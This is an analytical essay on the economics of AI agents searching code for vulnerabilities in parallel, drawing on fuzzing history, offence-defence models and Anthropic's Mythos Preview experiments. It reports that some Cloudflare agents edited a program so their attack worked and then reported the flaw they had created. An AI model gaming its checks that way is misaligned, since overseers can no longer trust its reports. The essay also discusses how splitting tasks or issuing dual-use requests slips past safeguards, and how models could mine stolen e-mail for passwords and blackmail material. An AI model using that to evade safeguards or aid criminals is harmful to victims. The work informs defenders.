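# Exhaustive Parallel Search by Cheap AI Agents and the Economics of Misuse

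## What exhaustive search by many agents means and how its cost is counted

An exhaustive search examines every place where a thing might be, instead of relying on a guess about where to look. Computers have done this for decades when a simple program could recognise the target. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, extend the method to material that previously only a skilled reader could judge, such as source code or private correspondence. Thousands of copies of a single model can run at once, each reading a different piece. The supply of experts used to limit such searches, but now the main limit is the price of computing. People who defend computer systems use the method to find and repair flaws. Criminals can use it too, and may give each copy exactly the same instruction as the defenders do.

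A program's source code might fill 10,000 files, a few of which contain a vulnerability, a flaw that someone could use to make the program do what it should not. The 10,000 files are the search space. The searcher assigns each file to one agent. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools, so it can open the file, run the program, look at the result and try something else. Every agent receives the same short instruction to look for vulnerabilities in its file and report them. A scaffold, the ordinary software around the model, hands out the files, runs the tools and collects the reports. In a parallel search like this one, the agents work at the same time and need not communicate, so 10,000 of them can finish in roughly the time that one takes, given enough computing power.

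Most agents will report nothing. Some will flag a flaw, and some of those flags will be wrong, since language models sometimes describe flaws that do not exist. An automatic check is a test that cheaply and reliably determines whether a flag is real. The standard case is the memory error, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it has reserved. A detector inside a test copy of the program halts it when this happens, so an agent can prove a flaw is real by supplying an input that triggers the detector. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a scaffold at the AI company Anthropic that works much like the example, with a different file for each agent, and write that such detectors "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations". Fuzzing, the older practice of feeding a program masses of generated inputs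 and watching for crashes, relies on the same kind of check. Many flaws cannot be checked this way. For example, a mistake in the rules about who may see which record does not cause a crash, so somebody has to work out what the rules were supposed to be.

### Dividing a search and dividing a goal

The word "decomposition" covers two very different practices. One is dividing a search space into many tasks of the same kind, any one of which may succeed alone, so nobody has to combine the answers. The other is dividing a harmful goal into different kinds of tasks whose answers are useful only when combined. For example, a burglar might ask a locksmith about a lock, a neighbour about the family's holidays and a shop about the alarm, and each question would sound innocent. When the questions go to a language model, researchers call this a decomposition attack, and they have built tests of whether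 safeguards detect it.

Failed requests do more damage to a plan that needs every part to succeed than to a search by many agents. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan has ten necessary parts and each request independently has a 90% chance of success. The whole plan then succeeds only about 35% of the time. Suppose instead that each agent in a search has a 1 in 400 chance of finding something. A thousand agents will produce at least one find about 92% of the time, even though nearly all of them fail. A safeguard that refuses one request in ten can therefore stop a ten-part plan, while it reduces the number of finds in a search by about a tenth. Real operations may mix the two, as when a criminal searches for a vulnerability and then has to combine it with other things to make an exploit, a working means of using it.

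The search also gives a safeguard less evidence for telling attackers from defenders. A request to look for vulnerabilities in one file is dual-use, because both groups would make it in the same words. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announced identity checks for people who do security work, gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", since the answer could lead to a repair or to a break-in. Telling the two apart depends mostly on who runs the search and what they do with the reports, and an agent with one file and one instruction has no evidence about either. Ownership of the code does not help much, because anyone may read open-source software. A safeguard could look for thousands of nearly identical requests, but a large defensive audit would produce the same pattern.

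### Counting the cost of a find

The price of one agent's run says little about what a search costs. A better measure is the cost per real find:

cost per real find = N(s + qv) / H

Suppose agents search N pieces at a cost of s each and flag a share q of them. The search costs N × s, and checking the flags at v each costs q × N × v. If there are H real finds, the cost per real find is (N × s + q × N × v) / H, which includes the cost of searching pieces with nothing in them and checking false alarms.

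In this example with invented numbers, the program has 10,000 files, each agent costs $2, the agents flag 5% of the files, and 25 of the resulting 500 flags are real. The two rows differ only in the price of a check.

| Cost of checking one flag | Search | Checking | Total | Per real find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $20,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 | $1,000 |
| $500 | $20,000 | $250,000 | $270,000 | $10,800 |

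At $500 a check, the agents account for about 7% of the bill. If computing became free, a find would still cost $10,000. Computing and checking cost the same when v = s/q, which here is $40. Above that figure, a better check saves more than a proportionally cheaper model does. A good automatic check matters so much to the economics because without one, the searcher still pays for skilled labour, only at a later stage, instead of paying mainly for computing.

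Checking costs do vary this widely in practice. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) examined warnings from static analysers, programs that scan code without running it, in an industrial setting. A person needed 10 to 20 minutes to check each warning, while a language model could do it for at most $0.12. The best methods, which paired a model with conventional analysis, removed 94 to 98% of the false warnings. If a similar filter were added to the $500 row of the table, and it discarded 95% of the false flags and none of the real ones, the cost of a find would fall from $10,800 to about $1,800. It is generous to assume that the filter keeps every real find. Losing some would lower H and shrink the saving.

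Using the same checking cost, v, for every flag is a simplification. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026), which models the schemes through which companies pay outsiders for reported flaws, acknowledges a similar weakness in its own arithmetic, since dismissing an obviously worthless report costs less than verifying a real one. False reports that look convincing cost more to dismiss. If the 475 false flags in the example cost $10 each to check and only the 25 real ones cost $500 each, a find would cost $1,490.

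*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) breaks the cost down further. It multiplies the hours spent on each step by the wage of the person who does it, and it treats confirming a flaw, judging whether anyone could exploit it, and triage by the report's recipients as separate steps. Its warning about poor systems applies here too. An agent that relies on superficial signs can raise many more candidates without finding many more real vulnerabilities, which increases the cost of checking however cheap the candidates were. In the formula, q rises and H stays the same. The formula also leaves out the cost of repair, which defenders must pay, and the cost of building an exploit and making money from it, which attackers must pay.

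N has to include the failed runs. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues point out that the run that found one old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. The full batch of a thousand runs cost just under $20,000.

A defender who wants every flaw the agents can find has to pay for a search of all 10,000 files, which costs $25,000 in the cheaper case, while an attacker may need only one flaw. If the 25 finds lie in different files and the agents search the files in random order, they reach the first after about 385 files on average, at a cost of a little under $1,000. The defender may still pay less per flaw than an outside auditor would charge.

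### Attacks that scale and attacks that do not

Long before language models, economists of computer crime asked what attackers can afford to do to each target. Close to two billion people used the internet, many of them careless about security, yet only a small fraction seemed to be harmed in a given year. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) offers an explanation based on how attackers' costs grow with the number of users they attack. An attack on N users brings in N × Y × V, where Y is the share of users who succumb and V is the average sum taken from each victim, so doubling the number of users doubles the revenue. In a scalable attack, such as spam, it less than doubles the cost, so C(2N) < 2C(N), where C(N) is the cost of attacking N users. A targeted attack takes effort on every user, so its cost doubles and C(2N) = 2C(N).

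Herley took a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million messages and earned $2,800, and assumed that it broke even. For the same money, an attacker who spent an hour of minimum-wage labour on each target could reach only 386 people. To earn as much, that attacker would have to make about 900,000 times more per target, through a higher success rate, richer victims or both. In one experiment that Herley cites, generic phishing (fraudulent messages that ask for passwords) succeeded 16% of the time and targeted phishing 72%, an improvement of 4.5 times. For the spam campaign to profit from an improvement of that size, tailoring could add no more than $0.00002 to the cost of each message, which is less than any person would work for. Targeted attackers therefore had to pick people with far more to lose than the average, and *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that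 these people's value must also be visible from outside. Everybody else was mostly safe from individual attention, even if their passwords were bad.

Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that an attack has to be profitable on average. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally let an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million customers' dogs costs far more than the information is worth. Some customers would be easy victims, but they escape because an attacker cannot tell in advance who they are.

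Choosing victims is thus a search with false alarms, which Herley later quantified in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014). If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and an attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to make a profit, the attacker must find an observable trait that is 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among the rest. Such traits are rare. Without one, the attacker can lose as much money on false positives as the true ones bring in, which is the case in the table's second row from the attacker's side.

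By Herley's definition, a search with one agent per file does not scale at all, because twice as many files cost twice as much. Agents change the price of each unit of attention, which had looked like the safest part of the old argument. Hetzel, Nemes and Müller-Quade (2026) remark in *Attack Once, Compromise All?*, a study of how attacks on voting systems and other protocols scale, that Herley's view of personalisation as unprofitable may no longer hold now that AI can do it.

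### Individual attention at machine prices

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that attackers have had to choose between putting great effort into one valuable target and using one crude attack on millions. In their toy model, the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the costs of finding the vulnerability and building the exploit. These costs barely depend on how many people use the software. An application with 10,000 users is easier to break than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier, so criminals have largely left obscure software alone. Honest researchers have too, because it brings little money or recognition. Cheap AI would make this software worth searching. It would also let criminals tailor attacks to each victim, for example by reading everything on a stolen computer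 for material that would embarrass its owner, whereas ordinary ransomware just encrypts the files and demands payment.

To test the first half of the argument, the researchers gave a model the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It flagged 54 as vulnerable. The researchers checked all 54 by hand and confirmed 19, including three of high severity. The computing cost $270, or about $14 per confirmed flaw. They did not price their own labour, but the search cost only $5 per flag, so checking almost certainly cost more than searching. They reported the flaws to the developers, one of whom replied and issued a repair, but a criminal could have run the same search and kept the results secret.

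The second half used about half a million e-mails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A language model found more than 600 passwords with over 95% precision, while a conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 with just under 70%. The scanning tool cost $1.50 to run, and the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100. The models therefore cost $0.00012 to $0.0002 per e-mail, six to ten times Herley's ceiling for tailoring a spam message. The comparison is loose, since reading mail and writing it are different tasks and a password may be worth more than a reply to spam, but it shows how far the cost of individual attention had already fallen below that of paying a person by the hour. A more capable model, given all of one employee's e-mails, inferred that he was having an affair with a colleague. Processing every mailbox that way would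 have cost several thousand dollars.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues did not think most of this was profitable in 2025. Companies with millions of users were offering an average bounty of $501 for flaws of the kind found in the extensions, so three serious flaws in software that hardly anyone used were unlikely to cover the cost of the search. Their argument rested on the trend toward cheaper, more accurate models. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, found the Enron passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4 had, at less than a hundredth of the price.

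Two parts of the case are weaker than the price trend. First, the 2025 paper argues that if 1% or 10% of attempted exploits fail because the model imagined the vulnerability, the attacker loses only that share of the value. That is true when a failed attempt costs next to nothing, but in the paper's own extension test, 35 of the 54 flags were false and a person had to check every one. Second, gaining access does not guarantee that a thief can get money out. Herley notes that banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them, so thieves depend on go-betweens to move the money on, and the supply of go-betweens limits the business more than the supply of stolen passwords does. Cheaper reading does not increase the supply of go-betweens. Blackmail avoids the bank's controls, which may be why it figures so prominently in the 2025 paper, but it still requires a victim who pays.

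The paper's estimate of what models could do has become outdated faster than its economics. It described models as not yet good at finding new vulnerabilities in popular software, and the model it used could not build demonstrations that would have saved the researchers from checking its findings themselves. By April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues had reported that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days, vulnerabilities unknown to the software's maintainers, in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked it in the evening to find a zero-day and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

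## Fuzzing: cheap automated search before language models

A fuzzer can often try more than a thousand inputs a second, and the simplest fuzzers need no knowledge of the program they test. Dennis Ritchie, a co-creator of the UNIX operating system, once fed a single line of 2,000 characters to every program in its main directory of tools. In a message quoted by McVoy (2022), his colleague Douglas McIlroy recalls that many of the programs crashed and nobody bothered to fix them.

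In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1990), Miller, Fredriksen and So fed random input to utilities, the small programs that do everyday jobs such as sorting text, and crashed 25 to 33% of them on every version of UNIX they tried. An earlier report on the work, *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of Operating System Utilities* (1989), covers almost 90 utilities on each of six versions, one of which had been through commercial product testing. When Miller, Koski and colleagues repeated the test for *Fuzz Revisited* in 1995, every system they could compare had become more reliable, though failures remained common. It Will Never Work in Theory's *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (2021) presents a rerun of this very cheap and well-known test thirty years after the first study. The rerun crashed or hung 12% of the utilities on Linux, 19% on FreeBSD and 16% on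 MacOS, somewhat higher rates than in 1995.

### Guided search on thousands of machines

Random characters rarely get far into a program that expects a structured file, because the program rejects them at once. Google (2011) avoided this problem when it fuzzed Adobe's Flash Player, which came with the Chrome browser. Its engineers took 20 terabytes of Flash files from the company's index of the web, recorded which parts of the player's code each file reached, and kept the smallest set that reached all the same code. This took 2,000 processor cores a week, or about 38 years for a single core, and left about 20,000 files, which the engineers used as starting points for fuzzing. Developer Fusion's *Google helps Adobe fix 80 crash and security issues in Flash Player* reported the result.

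AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), a fuzzer by Michal Zalewski, made this kind of guidance continuous. It records which branches of the code each input exercises. When an input reaches a new branch, AFL saves it and makes further changes to it. Suppose a program accepts only files that begin with four particular bytes, and checks them one at a time. Blind guessing would take about 4.3 billion attempts on average. A fuzzer that keeps each partial success needs about a thousand, if every attempt changes the first byte that is still wrong.

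Google's ClusterFuzz fuzzes Chrome around the clock, testing new builds and rerunning old crashes to check whether repairs have worked. In its first months it found 95 vulnerabilities, and developers fixed 44 of them before the faulty code reached a stable release, according to the Chromium Blog (2012). ClusterFuzz also rates the severity of each flaw and files the report itself. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reports that people on the Chrome team regarded the human review of those reports as a rubber stamp. The checking term in the cost formula was therefore close to zero, which is why the search could grow so large. By 2019, ClusterFuzz was running on more than 25,000 cores and had found more than 8,000 vulnerabilities, according to the summary of a Black Hat talk (*ClusterFuzz*, 2019). The summary also mentions that people still had to write the small programs that connect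 a fuzzer to the code under test and get the flaws fixed.

OSS-Fuzz offers the same service to open-source projects, many of which could not pay for it. In 2020 it covered 1,326 programs in 176 projects. By then, Google's fuzzing had found about 11,000 bugs in open-source software and 16,000 in Chrome. These totals include bugs that don't affect security.

### What one more flaw costs

The 2020 totals come from *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020), a study of what a company gains by adding machines once its fuzzers are finding little. Böhme and Falk ran two guided fuzzers, AFL and Google's LibFuzzer, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They ran LibFuzzer for six hours at a time, four times on each of 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz and 20 times on each of 25 programs that contained a known vulnerability. They ran AFL on six larger programs, for 90 days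 on libxml2 and 96 hours on each of the others.

The researchers simulated the extra machines by rescaling time. If one machine found a flaw in 64 minutes, they assumed that 64 machines would have found it in one minute. This assumes that machines share every useful input instantly and coordinate without overhead, so a real large search would cost more. In a small trial, 32 guided fuzzers that did not share their inputs scaled little better than 32 unguided ones.

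With 512 machines, the time needed to expose the vulnerabilities that one machine found in the 25 programs fell from 5 hours 40 minutes to less than a minute. Finding additional flaws in the same time took exponentially more machines, since each doubling added only a roughly constant number. A straight line fitted to the number of flaws found against the logarithm of the number of machines explained more than 97% of the variation. Some programs benefited less from extra machines. In the network analyser Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. In Libxml2, coverage jumped unexpectedly after a slower stretch. The line therefore summarises past results and can fail for a particular program.

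Böhme and Falk explain the pattern with a model of a fuzzer that draws inputs at random. If a single input has probability pᵢ of exposing flaw i, the expected number of flaws found after n inputs is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Running m machines multiplies the number of inputs tried, n, by m. If each input has probability pᵢ of triggering flaw i, the flaw will almost certainly stay hidden well below 1/pᵢ inputs and almost certainly be found well above that number. The measured curves match a power law, in which a few flaws are very easy to hit and a great many are very hard, so each doubling of machines exposes only a few more. If all flaws were equally hard to find, a moderate increase in machines would expose nearly all of them.

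Suppose a program has 30 flaws, and one machine needs an hour on average to find the easiest, with the average time doubling for each flaw after that.

| Machines | Flaws found in a day | Time to match one machine's day | Machine-days added by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 24 hours | – |
| 2 | about 7 | 12 hours | 1 |
| 32 | about 11 | 45 minutes | 16 |
| 1,024 | about 16 | 1.4 minutes | 512 |

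If a machine costs $1 a day, the first six flaws cost about 17 cents each and the sixteenth costs $512. To find one new flaw every day, the searcher has to double the total machine time used so far each day, which takes 512 machines on the eleventh day. Costs grow differently in a search with one agent per file, because the agents go through a list once, while a fuzzer draws at random and spends most of its time on behaviour it has already seen.

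The result holds for a given fuzzer. Cornelius Aschermann, one of the researchers whose comments Böhme and Falk collected, objected that the difficulty of finding a bug is not fixed. For example, a fuzzer that knows the grammar of the input can reduce the computation needed by orders of magnitude. Better methods change the probability that each input exposes a bug, whereas adding machines only increases the number of inputs tried.

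### When more searching helps defenders

Attackers can run fuzzers too, so cheaper search does not obviously favour either side. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that the balance between offence and defence can change with how much both sides spend. Writers on war often treat this balance as a fixed ratio between what an attacker must spend to win and what the defender spends. But a wall along half a border does little good because the attacker goes around it, while a wall twice as long may stop the attacker altogether.

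They apply the idea to zero-days with a simple model. A system has N vulnerabilities. The attacker's effort is enough to find A of them and the defender's enough to find D, each at random, and the defender fixes everything found. The attacker can then expect to hold

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

zero-days. With 100 vulnerabilities and equal effort, an attacker who finds 10 keeps 9 of them, because the defender has probably found only one of the same ten. If each side finds 50, the attacker keeps 25, which is the maximum. At 90 each the number is back down to 9, and at 100 it is zero. More investment therefore helps the attacker until both sides can find half of the flaws, and helps the defender after that. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which applies the argument to organisations that lag behind in technology, relates it to a basic asymmetry: an attacker can use any flaw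 that the defender has not yet found and fixed.

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better automated tools as an increase in both sides' effort, which would help attackers at first and defenders later. But they add that tools may lead both sides to the same flaws more often than human ingenuity does, which would favour defenders from the start, so they call the short-term effect ambiguous. In the long run, they expect defenders to gain if tools let them find a large majority of their flaws and do so faster than programmers introduce new ones.

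The model assumes that nobody introduces new flaws during the contest, that discoveries rise in proportion to effort until no flaws are left, and that the two sides' discoveries are independent. The history of fuzzing casts doubt on the first two assumptions. The 44 flaws that ClusterFuzz caught before release show that new code steadily brings new vulnerabilities, and in Böhme and Falk's curves, discoveries rise far less than proportionally with effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that diminishing returns do not overturn their basic mechanism. That is right if the defender can eventually find every flaw, but with returns that diminish this steeply, the defender may never do so.

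The invented program with 30 flaws shows why. Suppose the defender spends D machine-days fuzzing it and fixes every flaw found, and an attacker then spends A machine-days with the same fuzzer. The expected number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender missed is S(A + D) − S(D), which is about log₂(1 + A/D) for this program. If both sides spend the same amount of time, the attacker finds about one such flaw on average, whether each spends one machine-day or 1,024. A defender who spends ten times as much as the attacker cuts the expected number to 0.14. Increasing both sides' search time by the same factor does not help the defender until the search approaches the hardest flaw, which would take a single machine about 61,000 years to find.

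Any program of finite length has a finite number of flaws, but defenders need that number to be small enough that they can find and fix them all. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) considers whether vulnerabilities could be dense in the mathematical sense, meaning that there is always another between any two, as with fractions on a number line. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* treats the supply as finite but far from exhausted, and notes that continuous automated analysis of the same targets is still finding vulnerabilities after a decade. AISLE sells security tools, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the repeated tests of UNIX utilities also suggest it.

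### How often two searchers find the same flaw

If attackers and defenders seldom find the same flaws, a defender's repairs remove few of the flaws that attackers would find. Eric Rescorla used this reasoning in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) to argue that finding and patching vulnerabilities had little long-term value. How often the two groups find the same flaws also matters to governments, which have to decide whether to report a flaw or keep it for spying.

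*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, used rare data on 207 exploits from one private group, dating from 2002 to 2016, to look for signs that outsiders had found the same vulnerabilities. After a year, outsiders had found about 5.7% of a given stockpile. According to CyberScoop, the rate was 0.87% after 90 days and only 40% after 14 years. The exploits and their vulnerabilities lasted 6.9 years on average.

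Herr and colleagues found higher rates in public records. Of 2,679 serious vulnerabilities, 340, or 12.7%, had been reported by at least two different parties. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. It was 3.5% for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, but that figure is based on two duplicates among 57 records. An earlier version of the paper gave higher rates for both browsers, partly because it counted cases in which ClusterFuzz had reported the same flaw twice.

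Ablon and Bogart compared one secret collection with what became public, while Herr and colleagues compared people who were all willing to report. The blogger hboeck objects that nobody could derive the 5.7% from RAND's data without knowing every zero-day that every other group held. The data would miss a second discovery by a spy agency that kept the flaw secret, so the figure is better read as a minimum. The higher estimates also miss cases, because few people report a flaw after its fix is public and some projects do not record duplicates. Two groups found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, yet OpenSSL's records credit only one. However, reporters follow each other's work, so some of the recorded duplicates were not independent discoveries, which raises the estimates.

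The dispute matters less to Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument than it seems to. In their model, the share of an attacker's finds that the defender has also made equals D/N, the share of all flaws that the defender has found. As rough measures of D/N, 5.7% and 21.9% are both far below the 50% at which further investment starts to help the defender, and only the 14-year figure comes close. If both parties search the same easy places, their finds will overlap even if most flaws remain, which would make the defender's position look better than it is. Herr and Ablon (2017), in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, note that a low overlap rate alone cannot show whether flaws are plentiful or hard to find.

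When searchers use the same tool, their findings overlap far more. In the invented example, a defender and an attacker who each run the same fuzzer for one machine-day find about six flaws each, and about five are the same. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* describes a model by Katie Moussouris, then at the bug-bounty company HackerOne, that supports investing in tools for a similar reason. In the model, the overlap between offence and defence was 9% for young software and 0.8% for mature software. At such low rates, buying flaws one at a time removes few of those an attacker holds, and better tools would remove them faster. Those percentages are simulated, and all the measured rates predate language models. Two parties who give the same language model the same files may overlap more than human researchers did, but rates from 2017 don't show how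 much.

### What fuzzers missed and why defenders gained

Fuzzers miss flaws that cause no visible failure, such as showing users records they should not see. A fuzzer also has to reach the faulty code, and even then it may miss a flaw that appears only under a rare combination of conditions. Two of the known vulnerabilities in Böhme and Falk's experiments did not appear in any of 20 six-hour runs. Years of fuzzing also missed a flaw in the video library FFmpeg that a language model later found.

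Within those limits, defenders gained several advantages from how they used fuzzing. Google could outspend most attackers on computing and could test its code before releasing it. The input that causes a crash also lets a developer reproduce the fault and confirm the repair. OSS-Fuzz extended these advantages to volunteers. When they repair a shared library, every program that adopts the new version is protected. An attacker who started later with the same fuzzer would mostly rediscover flaws that defenders had already fixed.

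Finding flaws helps defenders only if somebody fixes them and users install the fixes. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model counts a flaw as closed as soon as the defender finds it, which was already untrue when Ritchie's colleagues left their crashing programs unfixed. A published patch can also show attackers where the flaw was, putting users who delay installing it in more danger than before. For this reason, *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a recent forecast on the forum LessWrong, predicts a difficult transition before AI favours defenders in the long run. The gap between finding and fixing is already wide. Shostack's *Vulnerability Finding* reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a search on behalf of defenders, produced 23,019 finds, which led to 88 published advisories.

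## One agent per file: searching code with language models

A fuzzer needs luck to hit the rare combination of conditions that triggers a deep flaw, but a language model can read the code and work out which input would trigger it. Carlini and colleagues tried this on a large scale at Anthropic in early 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company at first released only to selected partners. They published their method, their costs and some of the flaws that April.

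Each search began with a copy of the program and its source code inside a container, which had no connection to the internet or other systems. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to hold an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants might get a 1, and one that reads raw data from the internet or handles log-ins might get a 5. The scaffold then assigned one agent to each file, starting with the highest rated. An agent would read the code, identify a possible flaw, run the program to check whether it was real, and try again if it wasn't. It then reported either that it had found nothing or that it had found a flaw, with an input that demonstrated it. A final agent, also running Mythos Preview, read the reports and dropped those that were false or trivial, such as a fault that would affect one user in a million.

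The agents were less likely to report the same flaw hundreds of times because each had its own file. The ranking saved money by reducing the number of files to search, provided the flaws were in the files near the top.

About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that would let an outsider crash any OpenBSD machine that answered over the network. Several hundred runs on the video library FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found the flaw from 2010 that years of fuzzing had missed, along with several others. Carlini and colleagues thought the 2010 flaw would be hard to exploit.

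They also compared Mythos Preview with earlier models on about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz. Each model got one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where outside data enters a program. The researchers graded the worst crash from each run on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to complete control over what the program does next. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, two earlier Anthropic models, each reached the first step 150 to 175 times, the second about 100 times and the third once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the first two steps and a handful at the next two, and it reached the top step on ten programs. More than nine in ten of its runs produced no crash.

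### The price of the successful run

The run that found the old OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Finding the flaw would have meant paying about $20 a run until an agent read the right file and noticed it. If the files were searched in random order, that would have taken about 500 runs and $10,000 on average. A good ranking of the files would have reduced the number of runs. But another agent might have read the same file and missed the flaw, so a second batch could have cost $20,000 without finding it.

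A defender who fixes every flaw found can divide the cost of the search among them, which comes to roughly $330 to $560 each if "several dozen" means between 36 and 60. An attacker who can use only the most serious flaw bears the full cost of the search for that one flaw. The totals cover the runs but not the wages of the security professionals Anthropic hired to check reports by hand.

The costs also depend on the kind of flaw. Carlini and colleagues looked mainly for memory errors, partly because most critical software uses languages that allow them, and partly because a detector can confirm them without human judgement. All 112 reports from Opus 4.6 that the team sent to Firefox's developers were real, and the FFmpeg search had produced no false reports by the time the team published.

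Agents without such a check make many false claims. In *Revelio*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three general-purpose coding agents on programs with known memory errors. They told the agents to confirm each suspicion with a working input, but no software enforced this. Between 28% and 60% of the flaws the agents reported were false or could not be reproduced. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), an account of how the internet company searches its own code, describes agents that edited a program so that their attack would work, then reported the flaw they had created. Cloudflare therefore runs every demonstration against an unmodified copy of the program.

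After a detector finds a fault, somebody still has to decide whether it matters. Hou and colleagues left 16 confirmed faults out of their security results because faults of that type rarely do serious harm. Anthropic's hired reviewers gave exactly the same severity rating as Mythos Preview in 89% of 198 reports, and came within one level in 98%. In *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models*, Guillardoy and Nickels describe less accurate ratings at Okta, which makes log-in software. The models they used, including Mythos Preview, regularly overestimated severity, for example by treating code as open to the internet when it was not. The agents at Okta may have lacked information they needed to judge severity. A public library's source code reveals a good deal about how dangerous a flaw in it would be, but a company's source files may not show how it has set up its own systems.

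### Forty-five agents with a shared forum

Agents that search separate files without communicating can't learn from each other's findings. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) compares this arrangement with a swarm, a group of agents that coordinate. For the swarm, Anthropic gave 45 agents running Mythos Preview the same instruction, their own virtual machines and a forum where they could post messages. The agents searched 15 open-source projects, chose for themselves where to look and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid.

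The comparison counts tokens, the fragments of words in which models read and write and by which providers usually charge.

| | Independent agents | Swarm of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 6.5 million | 27 million |
| Vulnerabilities found | 21 | 266 |
| Tokens per find | about 310,000 | about 102,000 |
| Finds the other method missed | 9 | 254 |

By these figures, the swarm used a third as many tokens per find as the independent agents. But Anthropic had told the independent agents to look only in each project's core directories, and about half of the swarm's finds were outside them. The swarm had more code to search, and some of it may have been easier to search.

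If only the finds in the core directories count, the swarm made about 133 for its 27 million tokens, or roughly 203,000 tokens each. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable on this measure. But this figure overstates the tokens the swarm used per core find, because it includes all the tokens spent outside the core. If the tokens divided in the same proportion as the finds, the figure would fall back to about 102,000. The independent agents' count is also small enough that luck could have made it 15 or 28 instead of 21. The experiment therefore leaves open whether coordination reduces the tokens needed per find. It better supports the narrower claim that agents free to choose where to look found many flaws in places that the people directing the search had left out.

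The swarm kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, whereas Böhme and Falk's fuzzers needed twice as many machines for each small gain. So after 27 million tokens, the 15 projects apparently still contained many flaws that Mythos Preview could find.

Anthropic describes the methods as largely complementary because they had only 12 finds in common. Most of the swarm's finds were unique to it, but 12 of the independent agents' 21 finds duplicated the swarm's. Running the independent search after the swarm would therefore have added nine new flaws, at about 720,000 tokens each, seven times as many as the swarm used per flaw.

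The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how often two searchers find the same flaw when both use the same language model, which the 2017 studies could not measure. For human researchers, measured rates ranged from 5.7% to 21.9%. Here, the swarm had also found 12 of the independent agents' 21 flaws, or 57%. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, more searching starts to favour defenders once the overlap passes one half, so this result is just above the threshold. With only 21 finds, however, the true rate could be anywhere from a little over a third to about three quarters. The 57% probably also overstates the share of all flaws that the swarm had found, because copies of one model tend to notice the same things. That tendency helps a defender whose opponent uses the same model, but the 57% is a poor guide to the overlap with an opponent who uses a different one.

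### What another copy adds

Anthropic's agents made similar choices in several unrelated experiments. When 30 of them started work on a computer game at the same moment, 18 gave their working copy of the code the same name. Agents asked to write short stories, with no guidance on the subject, repeatedly came up with the same title. When another swarm was told to make something impressive, more than half of the agents chose one of the same two kinds of program. Agents built on one model differ only in the software around them and the information they receive, so when one makes a mistake, many others are likely to make it too. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more because they will have different backgrounds.

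Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) shows similar behaviour. Semgrep, which sells a code scanner, gave five models the whole file containing the old OpenBSD flaw, eight times each. Opus 4.6 missed the flaw every time. Qwen 3.6-plus, a Chinese model, pointed to the right function every time, though only once as its main finding. The results were reversed on a file from FreeBSD, another operating system, where Opus named the right function in seven of eight runs and Qwen in one. Eight more runs of either model would probably have repeated its earlier answers, but a single run of the other would have added something.

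The formula for fuzzing also applies here, with runs of a model in place of generated inputs. If a model finds a flaw on half of its runs, three runs will catch it 87.5% of the time, but if it never finds the flaw, more runs won't help. Suppose a program has 40 flaws, and a model finds 20 of them half the time and the other 20 never. On average, one run finds 10 flaws, two runs find 15 and three find 17.5, but even a thousand runs won't find more than 20. Finding the other 20 would require a different model, a better scaffold or new information.

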